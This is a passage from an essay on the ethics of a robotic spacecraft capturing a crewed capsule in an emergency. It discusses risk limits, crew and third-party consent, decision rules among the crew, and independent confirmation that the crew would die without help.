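Counting only expected deaths might justify more risk than the last row allows. A 70 per cent chance of saving three people outweighs a 1 per cent chance of killing seven on a nearby station. But the seven haven't agreed to the risk, and there are usually ways to reduce it. The rescue team can warn the station's operators, who can move it or have the crew shelter in their capsules. Planners should set the limit before any emergency, so that sympathy for a particular crew doesn't influence it.

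The crew can consent to risks to their own lives, and US practice offers a partial model. Aerospace America reported in 2021 that the FAA did not regulate the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft and required only their informed consent. In 2024 Congress extended the limits on such regulation to the start of 2028. But a passenger who accepts the risks of one company's capsule hasn't agreed to its capture by another company's robot. The consent form should cover capture, including what the robot may do if everyone aboard is unconscious. Controllers should also ask the crew for consent again early in the emergency, because a shortage of oxygen impairs judgement before people notice it.

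A rescue attempt affects everyone in the capsule, so the crew should agree before the flight on who decides if they disagree about accepting one. If they haven't, the commander should decide, and one person's refusal shouldn't prevent the others from being rescued. The capsule's owner should have no right to refuse a rescue in order to protect its property. The crew and the owner can't consent to risks on behalf of people in other spacecraft or on the ground.

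A named official from outside the servicer's company should also confirm that the crew will die without help, and record the evidence. A company that wants to prove its robot would have a reason to declare an emergency where there isn't one, and a frightened crew can misread its instruments. The robot's extra authority should apply only to that capsule and end when the crew is safe. A successful capture adds one success to the servicer's record, but the servicer still needs a separate safety case for the next dead satellite.
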